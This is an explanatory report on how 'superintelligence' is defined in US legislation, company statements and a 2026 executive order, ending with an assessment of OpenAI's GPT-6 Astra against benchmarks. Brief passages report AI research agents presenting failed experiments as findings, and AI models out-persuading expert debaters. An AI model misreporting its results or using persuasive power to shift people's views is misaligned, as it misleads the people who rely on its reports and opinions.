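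The definition of superintelligence does not have to include a safety margin, because the pause and the charters already give the government control over systems well below the threshold. Congress could ban only systems that outperform the best experts in nearly every field, or that could disempower humanity, and use charters to keep companies from getting close to building either. Supporters of the broad definition could reply that a later government might grant charters freely, while a permanent ban is harder to weaken. Permanence is an advantage, but it would be a greater one if the ban specified which humans a system has to outperform.

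Some people who share the sponsors' concerns also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two lawmakers deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar said others, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. But several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called a ban on developing superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times.

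### Where the bills stand

The Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the Senate had not debated the bill on the floor by June 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was unlikely from the start to pass a Congress with Republican majorities, and its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a priority if the party won both chambers in the November midterms.

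Supporters were still calling for a ban in late November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, who argued that action "can't wait until 2027". The article describes superintelligence as self-improving AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually all domains, which is much stricter than the performance test in the bill. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors of either bill would then have to reintroduce it, and could change its definition.

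## Companies and the White House: superintelligence as a name for AI

Company leaders have used "AGI" and "superintelligence" for machines that outperform the median person or any person, and sometimes without specifying a human comparison. In September 2026, President Donald Trump made "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's name for all AI, so the term can now include narrow systems such as spam filters.

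### What company leaders have meant

Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify which humans, and Morris and colleagues read it as requiring the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a much lower standard in a 2022 interview when he compared AGI to a "median human" who could be hired as a co-worker. Even that standard is higher than it sounds, because the median co-worker in an accounts department knows far more accounting than the median adult.

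The breadth the charter requires depends on whether work is measured by wages or by number of occupations. Suppose programming earns 55 percent of an economy's wages and nine other occupations earn 5 percent each. An AI that outperforms people only at programming would outperform them at "most" work by wages, but in only one of the ten occupations.

On the *Big Technology* podcast in December 2025, Altman suggested a test for superintelligence: whether a system would do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a large scientific laboratory. This compares the system with the best individual in each job. Allowing AI help makes the test unusually strict, because a person with access to the system could copy its decisions. The same problem led Genewein and colleagues to limit people to the technology of 2010.

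Altman's test can still work, because people don't copy every decision. He gave the example of chess, where a person and a program together could once beat the program alone, until programs became so strong that the person only made the play worse. The same could happen in business. Suppose that overruling a wrong decision corrects it and overruling a right one spoils it:

| | AI alone, right out of 100 | Wrong decisions the executive corrects | Right decisions the executive spoils | AI and executive together |
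|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI | 60 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Later AI | 90 | 2 | 8 | 84 |

Only the later AI could pass, because it does better without the executive, while the earlier one does better with the executive. This is hard to check for the jobs Altman chose, because no country is likely to make an AI president as a trial, and nobody can rerun a term of office with a different president.

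Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that superintelligence is AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Taken literally, this allows no exceptions, even for tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. It also doesn't specify whose intelligence the AI must surpass. Caporal summarizes the definition in Meta's 2026 annual report as AI that surpasses human intelligence, without "in every way".

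Zuckerberg also promised in July 2025 to build "personal superintelligence for everyone in the world". "Personal" describes who would have the technology, not how capable it would be. *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026) reports that he made the same case in August 2026, warning that concentrating AI power threatens individual empowerment. According to Dünya's *ABD'li teknoloji devlerinin gelirleri arttı*, when Meta released its third-quarter results, he described the release of its first advanced models, Muse and Muse Wonder, as progress towards personal superintelligence. An assistant that millions of people find useful could be progress towards that goal even if it were no better than any of them at anything.

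In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft introduced "humanist superintelligence", advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This defines the technology mainly by its purpose, which a machine no better than an average clerk could also serve. As an example, he described a medical system that diagnoses at expert level. This compares AI with experts, but in only one field, as in Bostrom's "engineering superintelligence".

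Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. A laureate is usually far above the 99th percentile of scientists but need not be the best in the world, so a machine could meet this standard in every field and still be less capable than the best person in each.

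Amodei also expects such a system to run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares this to a country of geniuses in a data centre. This changes the comparison from one laureate to millions, more than the 700,000 geniuses on Bostrom's MegaEarth, though most laureates are not as brilliant as Newton.

| Who and when | Term | Compared with | Breadth |
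|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | AGI | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work |
| Altman, 2022 | AGI | A median co-worker | The work of a hired colleague |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Superintelligence | "Human intelligence", unspecified | "Every way" |
| Suleyman, November 2025 | Humanist superintelligence | Experts, in the medical example | Possibly a single field |
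| Altman, December 2025 | Superintelligence | Any person, even with AI's help | Three leadership jobs |

Amodei's standard for "powerful AI" is higher than Suleyman's for a medical superintelligence, so the more modest name belongs to the more capable machine.

### Claims of arrival

In July 2026 Altman said that the world was "in the singularity", a term for a period when AI advances too fast for people to follow or predict. This claim is about speed, so it could be true before any machine generally outperformed the best people. Altman had made a similar claim in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that the takeoff had started.

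Caporal quotes a post of 6 September 2026 in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made a claim about ability: "AGI has arrived". The post followed OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model. Whether Huang was right depends on how AGI is defined. A system could equal a median co-worker at most tasks and still not outperform people at most paid work. It would then be AGI by Altman's 2022 comparison but not by OpenAI's charter.

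In November Meta's Alexandr Wang said "Superintelligence is arriving". By the definition Zuckerberg gave investors, this means that machines will soon surpass human intelligence in every way. Wang did not say that any existing system has done so, and he gave no date by which one would. But by November Zuckerberg was also saying "super intelligence" on an earnings call where he would earlier have said "AI". If Wang was using the word in that sense, he was describing something that has existed for decades.

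### Executive Order 14434

Zuckerberg changed his wording after Trump signed an order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites the order as Executive Order 14434, 91 Fed. Reg. 63129. The order's full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as the technologies that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code calls artificial intelligence.

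That section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, describes a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by people. The system perceives its environment, automatically builds a model from what it perceives, and uses the model to work out what to report or do.

The definition mentions people only as the source of objectives and some of the inputs, never as the standard of performance. The order's "Super Intelligence" therefore doesn't require a system to outperform any group of people by any margin, to handle a minimum range of tasks, or even to be good at its own task. A spam filter that learns from labelled emails would probably count even if it made more mistakes than a careful office worker, because someone gives it an objective and its predictions decide where each message goes.

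The order tells agencies to use the new name in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, and policy and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. It does not change any statute or require agencies to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants. The law firm Arnold & Porter adds that the order places no obligations on private parties and has no penalty. Another firm, Wiley, likewise concludes in a summary on Mondaq that the order changes federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers.

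The order could still affect businesses because, under one clause, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in any applicable setting. The order does not explain what this means for a company that offers an agency "AI software". Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, but suggests that they may want to keep the original terms when they cite existing laws or contracts. A single document may therefore have to use both names.

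Trump went further than the order on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he did not mention a penalty.

### The administration's reasons

According to the order's opening section, today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists first used the term "artificial intelligence", about seventy years ago. This compares the technologies with past expectations rather than with people. It is also doubtful as history, because early researchers expected more than today's systems can do, and expected it sooner. The researchers who named the field proposed in 1955 to find out how machines could simulate every feature of intelligence. Ten years later, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century.

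Another reason is the word "artificial". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the word makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he said, "it's not artificial. It's very powerful." In a fact sheet, the White House argues more mildly that "artificial intelligence" implies a technology that only imitates or automates human intelligence.

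"Artificial" can mean either man-made, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers. The scientists who named the field meant man-made, and Trump is right that some people may hear the other meaning. That is a reason to drop "artificial", but not to add "super". "Machine intelligence" would not suggest that the intelligence is fake or that the machine is better than anyone.

Hindustan Times also describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's opinion of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent preferred stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. If this was the aim, the administration's choice of name was risky, because campaigners against superintelligence have spent years associating the word with machines that escape human control, and some of that fear could spread to ordinary software.

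### One sentence with two meanings

Under the order, "the agency uses superintelligence" may mean only that the agency has a spam filter, whereas in Good's sense it means that the agency has a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

The White House has already used the new term for America.gov, a website that opened on the day Trump signed the order and answers questions about government services in plain language. According to MeriTalk, the site runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and should later handle passport renewals. The White House's description is correct under the order, but a reader who knows only the older meaning would think the White House was claiming that the government has a machine more capable than any human expert.

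The two meanings affect other sentences differently:

| Statement | Under the order | In Good's sense |
|---|---|---|
| The agency uses superintelligence | It has at least one AI system of any quality | It has a machine far better than the cleverest person at everything |
| The agency does not use superintelligence | It has no AI at all | It has no such machine, which is unremarkable |
| Superintelligence arrived decades ago | True | False |
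| Congress should ban superintelligence | Congress should ban all AI, including spam filters | Congress should ban a machine that nobody has yet built |

An agency that "uses superintelligence" has done something extraordinary in Good's sense but ordinary under the order. Adding "not" makes the order's reading the stronger claim, because an agency that "does not use superintelligence" would have to do without even a spam filter.

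Good's machine would almost certainly count as Super Intelligence under the order too, even if it had escaped human control. Under the statute, a machine only has to be *able* to work towards "human-defined objectives", so one that could do so but refused would still count. The term therefore doesn't distinguish a spam filter from a machine that nobody can control.

Some people objected early on that the term already had a meaning. Croxton's (2026) *'Super Intelligence'*, published a week before the order, describes the rebranding as using "an existing term of art". According to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*, David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, told the SF Standard that superintelligence means vastly superhuman AI that would be very difficult or impossible to control.

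Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* raises the more practical worry that someone who hears that a chatbot is a superintelligence may conclude it knows better than they do. They may then check its answers less carefully or let it act for them more readily. The article cites no experiment, but the concern is reasonable for a site like America.gov, where a wrong answer could leave someone without a benefit or a passport.

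In defence of the order, legal definitions often differ from everyday ones, and this one is easier to apply than any that requires a comparison with people. An official can decide whether a program is Super Intelligence without testing it against radiologists or chess players. The capital letters and the space also distinguish the new name from the old term in careful writing, but they don't help in speech, and headline writers often capitalise everything.

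### A definition for Congress

The order's definition may be temporary. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, 60 days to submit proposed legislative language for a federal definition of Super Intelligence. He had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, and to propose matching changes to other laws. The deadline was 28 November. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and the White House does not appear to have published it by early December, so it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered it.

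The new definition is supposed to reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and letting Americans "achieve what was previously impossible". These would make a poor legal test, because a telescope also lets people do what was previously impossible, and a word processor arguably amplifies ingenuity. The section comes closest to a threshold when it describes frontier systems that do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but that phrase doesn't specify whose intelligence or how much more. Kratsios would have to add a comparison group himself or leave people out of the definition again.

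Suppose an agency has 200 systems that meet the present definition of AI, ten of which are frontier models. Congress could adopt the new term in at least three ways:

| What Congress does | Systems that count as SI | What happens to laws on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Renames AI and keeps the definition | 200 | They cover the same 200 systems |
| Replaces AI with a narrower SI | 10 | They no longer cover 190 systems |
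| Adds a narrower SI and keeps AI as well | 10 | They still cover all 200 systems |

The last option looks the most sensible, because it would give frontier systems their own name and leave existing laws intact. But it fits badly with the order, which directs the executive branch not to use the term "artificial intelligence", so officials would have no approved term for the other 190 systems. The first option avoids this problem, but the definition would still not reflect the capabilities the order attributes to the technology.

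Only Congress can change the statute, but the president can change the order's definition of SI by issuing another order. The executive branch's definition could then differ from the legal definition of AI. Wiley notes that contracts, grant programs, reporting obligations and agency guidance also rely on the statutory definition. A narrower definition could release a contractor from a reporting duty even though its software had not changed.

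Wiley expects companies to face inconsistent rules if states keep the old terminology. It thinks the proposal to Congress could include language to override state AI laws, although the order does not mention this.

### The accord and the talks with China

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies have promised to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

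Trump signed the order and the Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day, but the accord uses the name for a much smaller group of systems. It refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". A firm that makes only spam filters produces Super Intelligence under the order but has no reason to follow the accord.

A few days earlier, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to White House documents on Xi's state visit of 23–25 September, as reported in MK's *«ИИ на СИ»* (2026). The United States calls the talks that the two governments arranged a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its own statement, China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

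The difference in names matters little while the two sides only talk, but it would matter more in a binding agreement. If both countries promised to report accidents involving "super intelligence", they would have to report faulty spam filters under the order's meaning, but under Good's they would have nothing to report until someone built a machine that surpassed every human mind. Negotiators would probably want something in between, such as accidents involving frontier models, which neither meaning singles out.

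### Earnings calls and the SEC

Some companies adopted the new name quickly. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, said he would rename SpaceXAI "SpaceXSI", and Huang welcomed the opportunities of "superintelligence" in a post on X. The Free Press Journal notes that the companies that signed the accord did not agree to use its terminology. It also points out that Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, more than a year before the order.

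On third-quarter earnings calls, Zuckerberg and Musk replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", while the chief executives of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI", according to a Tom's Guide article that draws on a CNBC report. Alphabet owns Google, which signed the accord, so not all of the signatories changed their vocabulary. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, also adopted the new term. According to Dünya, he said that customers were deploying super intelligence in ways that transform their entire operating models.

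24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) gives a conflicting account of Microsoft. It repeats a Yahoo Finance post of 22 October which claimed that Microsoft had switched to "SI" in its earnings release that week. The claim is probably mistaken, because Mediafax's *„Cash is king” în cursa AI* places Microsoft's results around 28 October, almost a week later.

SpaceX's accounts include a segment called "Super Intelligence (SI)". It earned $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than the company's satellite internet business Starlink, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips*. The segment runs the chatbot Grok but also rents out computing capacity, so part of its revenue is rent that SpaceX presumably earns whatever its customers run on the computers.

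On Saturday 28 November Trump announced that the new name would become compulsory beyond the government. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes his post that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". Trump was complaining about a Fox News presenter who had said "artificial intelligence", and added that Atkins "likes ACCURACY in language!" But the SEC regulates financial markets and companies that sell shares on them, so its rule would probably not apply to what television presenters say.

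According to Bloomberg, the SEC has some authority to define terms and to tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors, and its staff could issue guidance and question companies that kept writing "AI" in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including an analysis of what the change would cost companies. It could also face a lawsuit under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately gave details. Maalaimalar's *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* reports that the SEC had not published a proposed rule by the time of Trump's announcement. The September order does not bind independent regulators like the SEC.

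A mandatory name could make company filings less informative. Caporal reports that 437 of 515 large US companies mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used a term such as "AGI" or "superintelligence". An investor who searches those reports for "superintelligence" today finds only Meta, which claims to be working towards it. If every company had to write "super intelligence" for AI, the same search could return all 437 companies, most of which use AI for ordinary tasks. Meta would then need a different term for the AI it hopes will surpass human intelligence.

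## GPT-6 Astra: one model judged by each definition

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It scores high enough to meet some of the definitions of superintelligence in use, but not others. Only Astra's own results can show which ones it meets, because another model's abilities are not evidence about Astra, even if OpenAI built both.

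### The human standard in a benchmark

When a benchmark compares AI with people, the result can depend on which people are chosen. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples of changed grids and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that members of the public solved 75 percent of the tasks they attempted (66 percent if each test grid counts separately). But each task was solved by at least two people, so as a group they score 100 percent. OpenAI reports 95.0 percent for Astra, which is above the average person's score but below the group's.

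The group has a perfect score because Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. A group can reach that score without any exceptional members. If ten people each have a 75 percent chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two succeed is over 99.99 percent.

This group scores 100 percent, so a machine can at best tie it. Astra easily beats the average person on this test, but it ties the best person on 95 of every 100 tasks and does worse on the other five.

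### ARC-AGI-3 and the median finisher

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short computer games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes how it sets the human standard. About ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they needed and takes the middle one, or the third if four finished. The AI's score on the level is then

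(h / a)²

where h is that person's number of actions and a is the AI's. An AI that needs twice as many actions scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. A very efficient AI can earn up to 115 percent on a level, but no more than 100 percent on a whole game.

Suppose ten people try a level. Six give up, and the other four finish in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The standard is 40. An AI that also needs 40 actions scores 100 percent. It has done better than seven of the ten people, the same as one and worse than two, so it is well above the median person but well below the best.

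Players often gave up. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145 (42 percent) were completed. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished. Two games had only two finishers each, out of 14 and 12 players. The hidden games that ARC Prize uses to score models are harder than the public ones. The standard is therefore the median finisher, which is harder to meet than the median adult.

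ARC Prize's claim that the games are "100% solvable by humans" is true of the group, but it doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all.

ARC Prize has also changed the comparison group once. It originally used the second-best finisher, but switched to the median because a single lucky run could set the standard. In the example above, the second-best finisher needed 30 actions, so an AI that needed 40 would have scored 56 percent instead of 100. The switch changed actual scores by only about half a percentage point because the best models were scoring below 1 percent at the time.

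momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post from the LessWrong community, accuses ARC Prize of choosing its metric to get high human scores and low AI ones. The post objects that the standard leaves out everybody who failed, and that the test cannot measure superhuman performance. Both points are correct, though the scoring rules are public. The first means that the gap of early 2026, with people at 100 percent and AI below 1 percent, exaggerated how far models were behind an ordinary person. The second means that a score near 100 percent doesn't show how far ahead a model is.

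### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

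| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | $23,457 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in one harness scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the other.

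The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests them all the same way. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people remember their last move without having to write it down. However, ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the Standard harness.

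A score of 62.7 percent is hard to compare with human performance because different results could produce it. Astra could have finished every level, using about 26 percent more actions on each than the median finisher, or it could have played most levels very well and failed to finish the rest.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96.0 percent of levels, and on average about half as many. This is strong evidence that Astra learns this kind of game faster than a typical successful player. The result doesn't show how often Astra beat the fastest player.

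OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which means that the test can no longer distinguish it from a better system. A system that needed half as many actions as Astra would also score about 100 percent. ARC Prize agrees that Astra has passed human parity on the benchmark, but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most of the skills people acquire have neither.

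The runs were also expensive. ARC Prize used a set of 55 games, so the 99.9 percent run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost five times as much as human labour, but Astra cost more than 25 times as much as a person's attempt. Playing these games isn't a job, but the comparison shows that a model can match people at a task and still fail a definition that limits cost.

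### Against the strongest people

Astra's best results are in mathematics. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The announcement gives scores for other models but none for people. The writer of each problem could presumably solve it, so the writers together would score 100 percent and narrowly beat Astra. A single mathematician would probably score far lower than Astra, because the problems cover many specialised fields.

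Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in many subjects, shows the same contrast more sharply. Astra answers 57.2 percent of them correctly with tools, which is almost certainly a higher score than any person could get on the whole exam. But the expert who wrote each question knew its answer, and Astra gets 43 percent of the questions wrong. Even if some of the official answers are mistaken, Astra is far from beating the best human on each question.

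Unsolved problems are a better way to compare a model with the best people, because nobody has the answer in advance. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240. According to OpenAI, Astra then helped establish a bound of 186. It also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

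Astra has arguably gone beyond a whole field of experts on these two problems. But the word "helped" leaves it unclear how much people contributed, and Astra could build on everything the field had published. Two problems in one branch of mathematics are also a very small part of the "virtually all tasks" that Genewein and colleagues require for superintelligence.

Other systems have produced comparable results that do not count towards Astra. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model. Outlook India reports that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude attempted the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that remains unsolved, and improved a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Two mathematicians examined the result, which has a proof that a computer can check.

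*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several programming contests in which AI agents beat human experts, including one to train a small language model as fast as possible. All took place before Astra's release, and each had a fixed measure of success that the agents could repeatedly try to improve. Astra's own scores on programming benchmarks are less decisive. It gets 74.1 percent on DeepSWE and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and OpenAI gives no human results for either.

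The most careful comparison with top performers is about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models argue for political positions in typed conversations, then measured how far listeners' opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of listeners who had chatted about something else. The study tested Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Astra.

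| Human persuaders | Movement they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 | 0.0 |

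The AI's lead halves as the comparison group improves from ordinary people to coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's ability separately. The highest of their 318 individual estimates was a 9.9-point shift in opinion, 4.0 points less than the AI's. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, so they repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three estimates then exceeded the AI's by more than the usual margin of error, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

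The last row shows how much the conditions matter. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. These models are better than any individual in the study at this task if speed is part of intelligence, as Genewein and colleagues think, but level with the best if it isn't, as Chalmers argues.

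In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a children's charity. All of this took place in text, which gives a fast writer an advantage that a speaker in the same room would not have.

### Rejected papers and unfinished tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do research when nobody has told them how to measure success. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credits for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

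They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but their judgment was poor. They tested good ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked AI reviewers for criticism dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They stopped after using less than half of their budget. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

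The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own way of answering the question. Two papers is also a very small sample. But the faults they found are specific, and the AI reviewers had noticed many of them too.

This result comes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra might do better. The agents failed to match teams of specialists who had spent months on the question, so they are not better than expert groups at everything. They could still be better than the median adult, who could not have started either project.

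Astra's weak spots are long practical tasks. OpenAI reports that it scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Astra scores 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, another computer-use test, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. These scores are among the best in OpenAI's comparison, but Astra still leaves many tasks unfinished.

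### The uneven profile

Astra scores 97.6 percent on research mathematics and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The gap may mean that Astra's abilities are uneven, or jagged, compared with people's, or only that one test is harder than the other. Distinguishing between these explanations requires human scores on both tests.

| | Astra | Ordinary office workers, if the test is easy for people | Ordinary office workers, if it is hard for people |
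|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | About 0% | About 0% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 90% | 20% |

The human figures here are invented. If office workers could do 90 percent of the AutomationBench tasks, Astra would be far better than them at mathematics and far worse at their own work. If they could do only 20 percent, Astra would be better at both.

Comparing Astra with another model avoids this problem. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, scores 87.8 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, about 10 points below Astra, but 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, about 8 points above it. So neither model is simply "more intelligent," and their ranking depends on how much weight each test gets.

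According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, people still report that language models that excel at advanced mathematics sometimes fail at primary-school problems, or answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. The ARC Prize Foundation's explanation is that models do well when their training covered the subject thoroughly and there is an exact way to check the answer, as there is for a proof or a program that has to pass a test. Opus 4.8 failed at judging whether a research question deserved another week of work, which can't be checked exactly.

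The Foundation called "jagged" an imprecise word for this in spring 2026, when every model scored below 1 percent on its games. In its view, the models remained tied to the tasks they trained on. Astra's later success at games it had never seen weakens that claim, unless OpenAI trained it on large numbers of similar games. The Foundation had already suspected something like this with its earlier puzzles, after Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it.

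### The verdicts

Here, "cannot be tested" means that the necessary human results do not exist or that the definition leaves out something a tester would need.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the median adult on nearly every task | Cannot be tested yet | Ahead of typical people on both ARC tests, but many of the tests for attention, learning and social cognition do not exist |
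| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | Not met, as released | It refuses some of the work that security professionals do |
| Better than every individual overall | Cannot be tested | Nobody has agreed on the weights for a total |
| Better than the best human on each task | Not met | It misses 43% of Humanity's Last Exam and at best draws on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Better than large groups of experts | Not met | A group can always give the task to its best member |
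| Sanders–Casar bill | Cannot be tested | The bill does not specify which humans a system must exceed |
| White House order | Met | The order requires no comparison with people |

**The median adult.** This is probably the closest of the undecided cases. Astra outscores typical people on every test both have taken, and most adults would score close to zero in research mathematics. The doubt is about tasks that are easy for people but hard for a model, such as learning a job over several months or noticing that a colleague is upset. If the definition requires only most tasks, as Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI does, Astra probably meets it.

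**The 90th-percentile professional.** The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercial systems, and OpenAI says that the version of Astra on sale at launch refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, including demonstrations of how an attacker could exploit a weakness. Some security testers write these regularly. A system that refuses this work will probably fail to outperform them on 90 percent of their tasks, even if it is capable of doing the work. This failure is a technicality, and OpenAI planned to relax the restriction for some users. Without the restriction, it would be unclear whether Astra meets the definition, because nobody has compared it with good professionals in every occupation.

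**Every individual overall.** Astra would very likely beat everyone alive on an average of written academic tests, but it might not on a measure that gave heavy weight to practical work or to running a research project.

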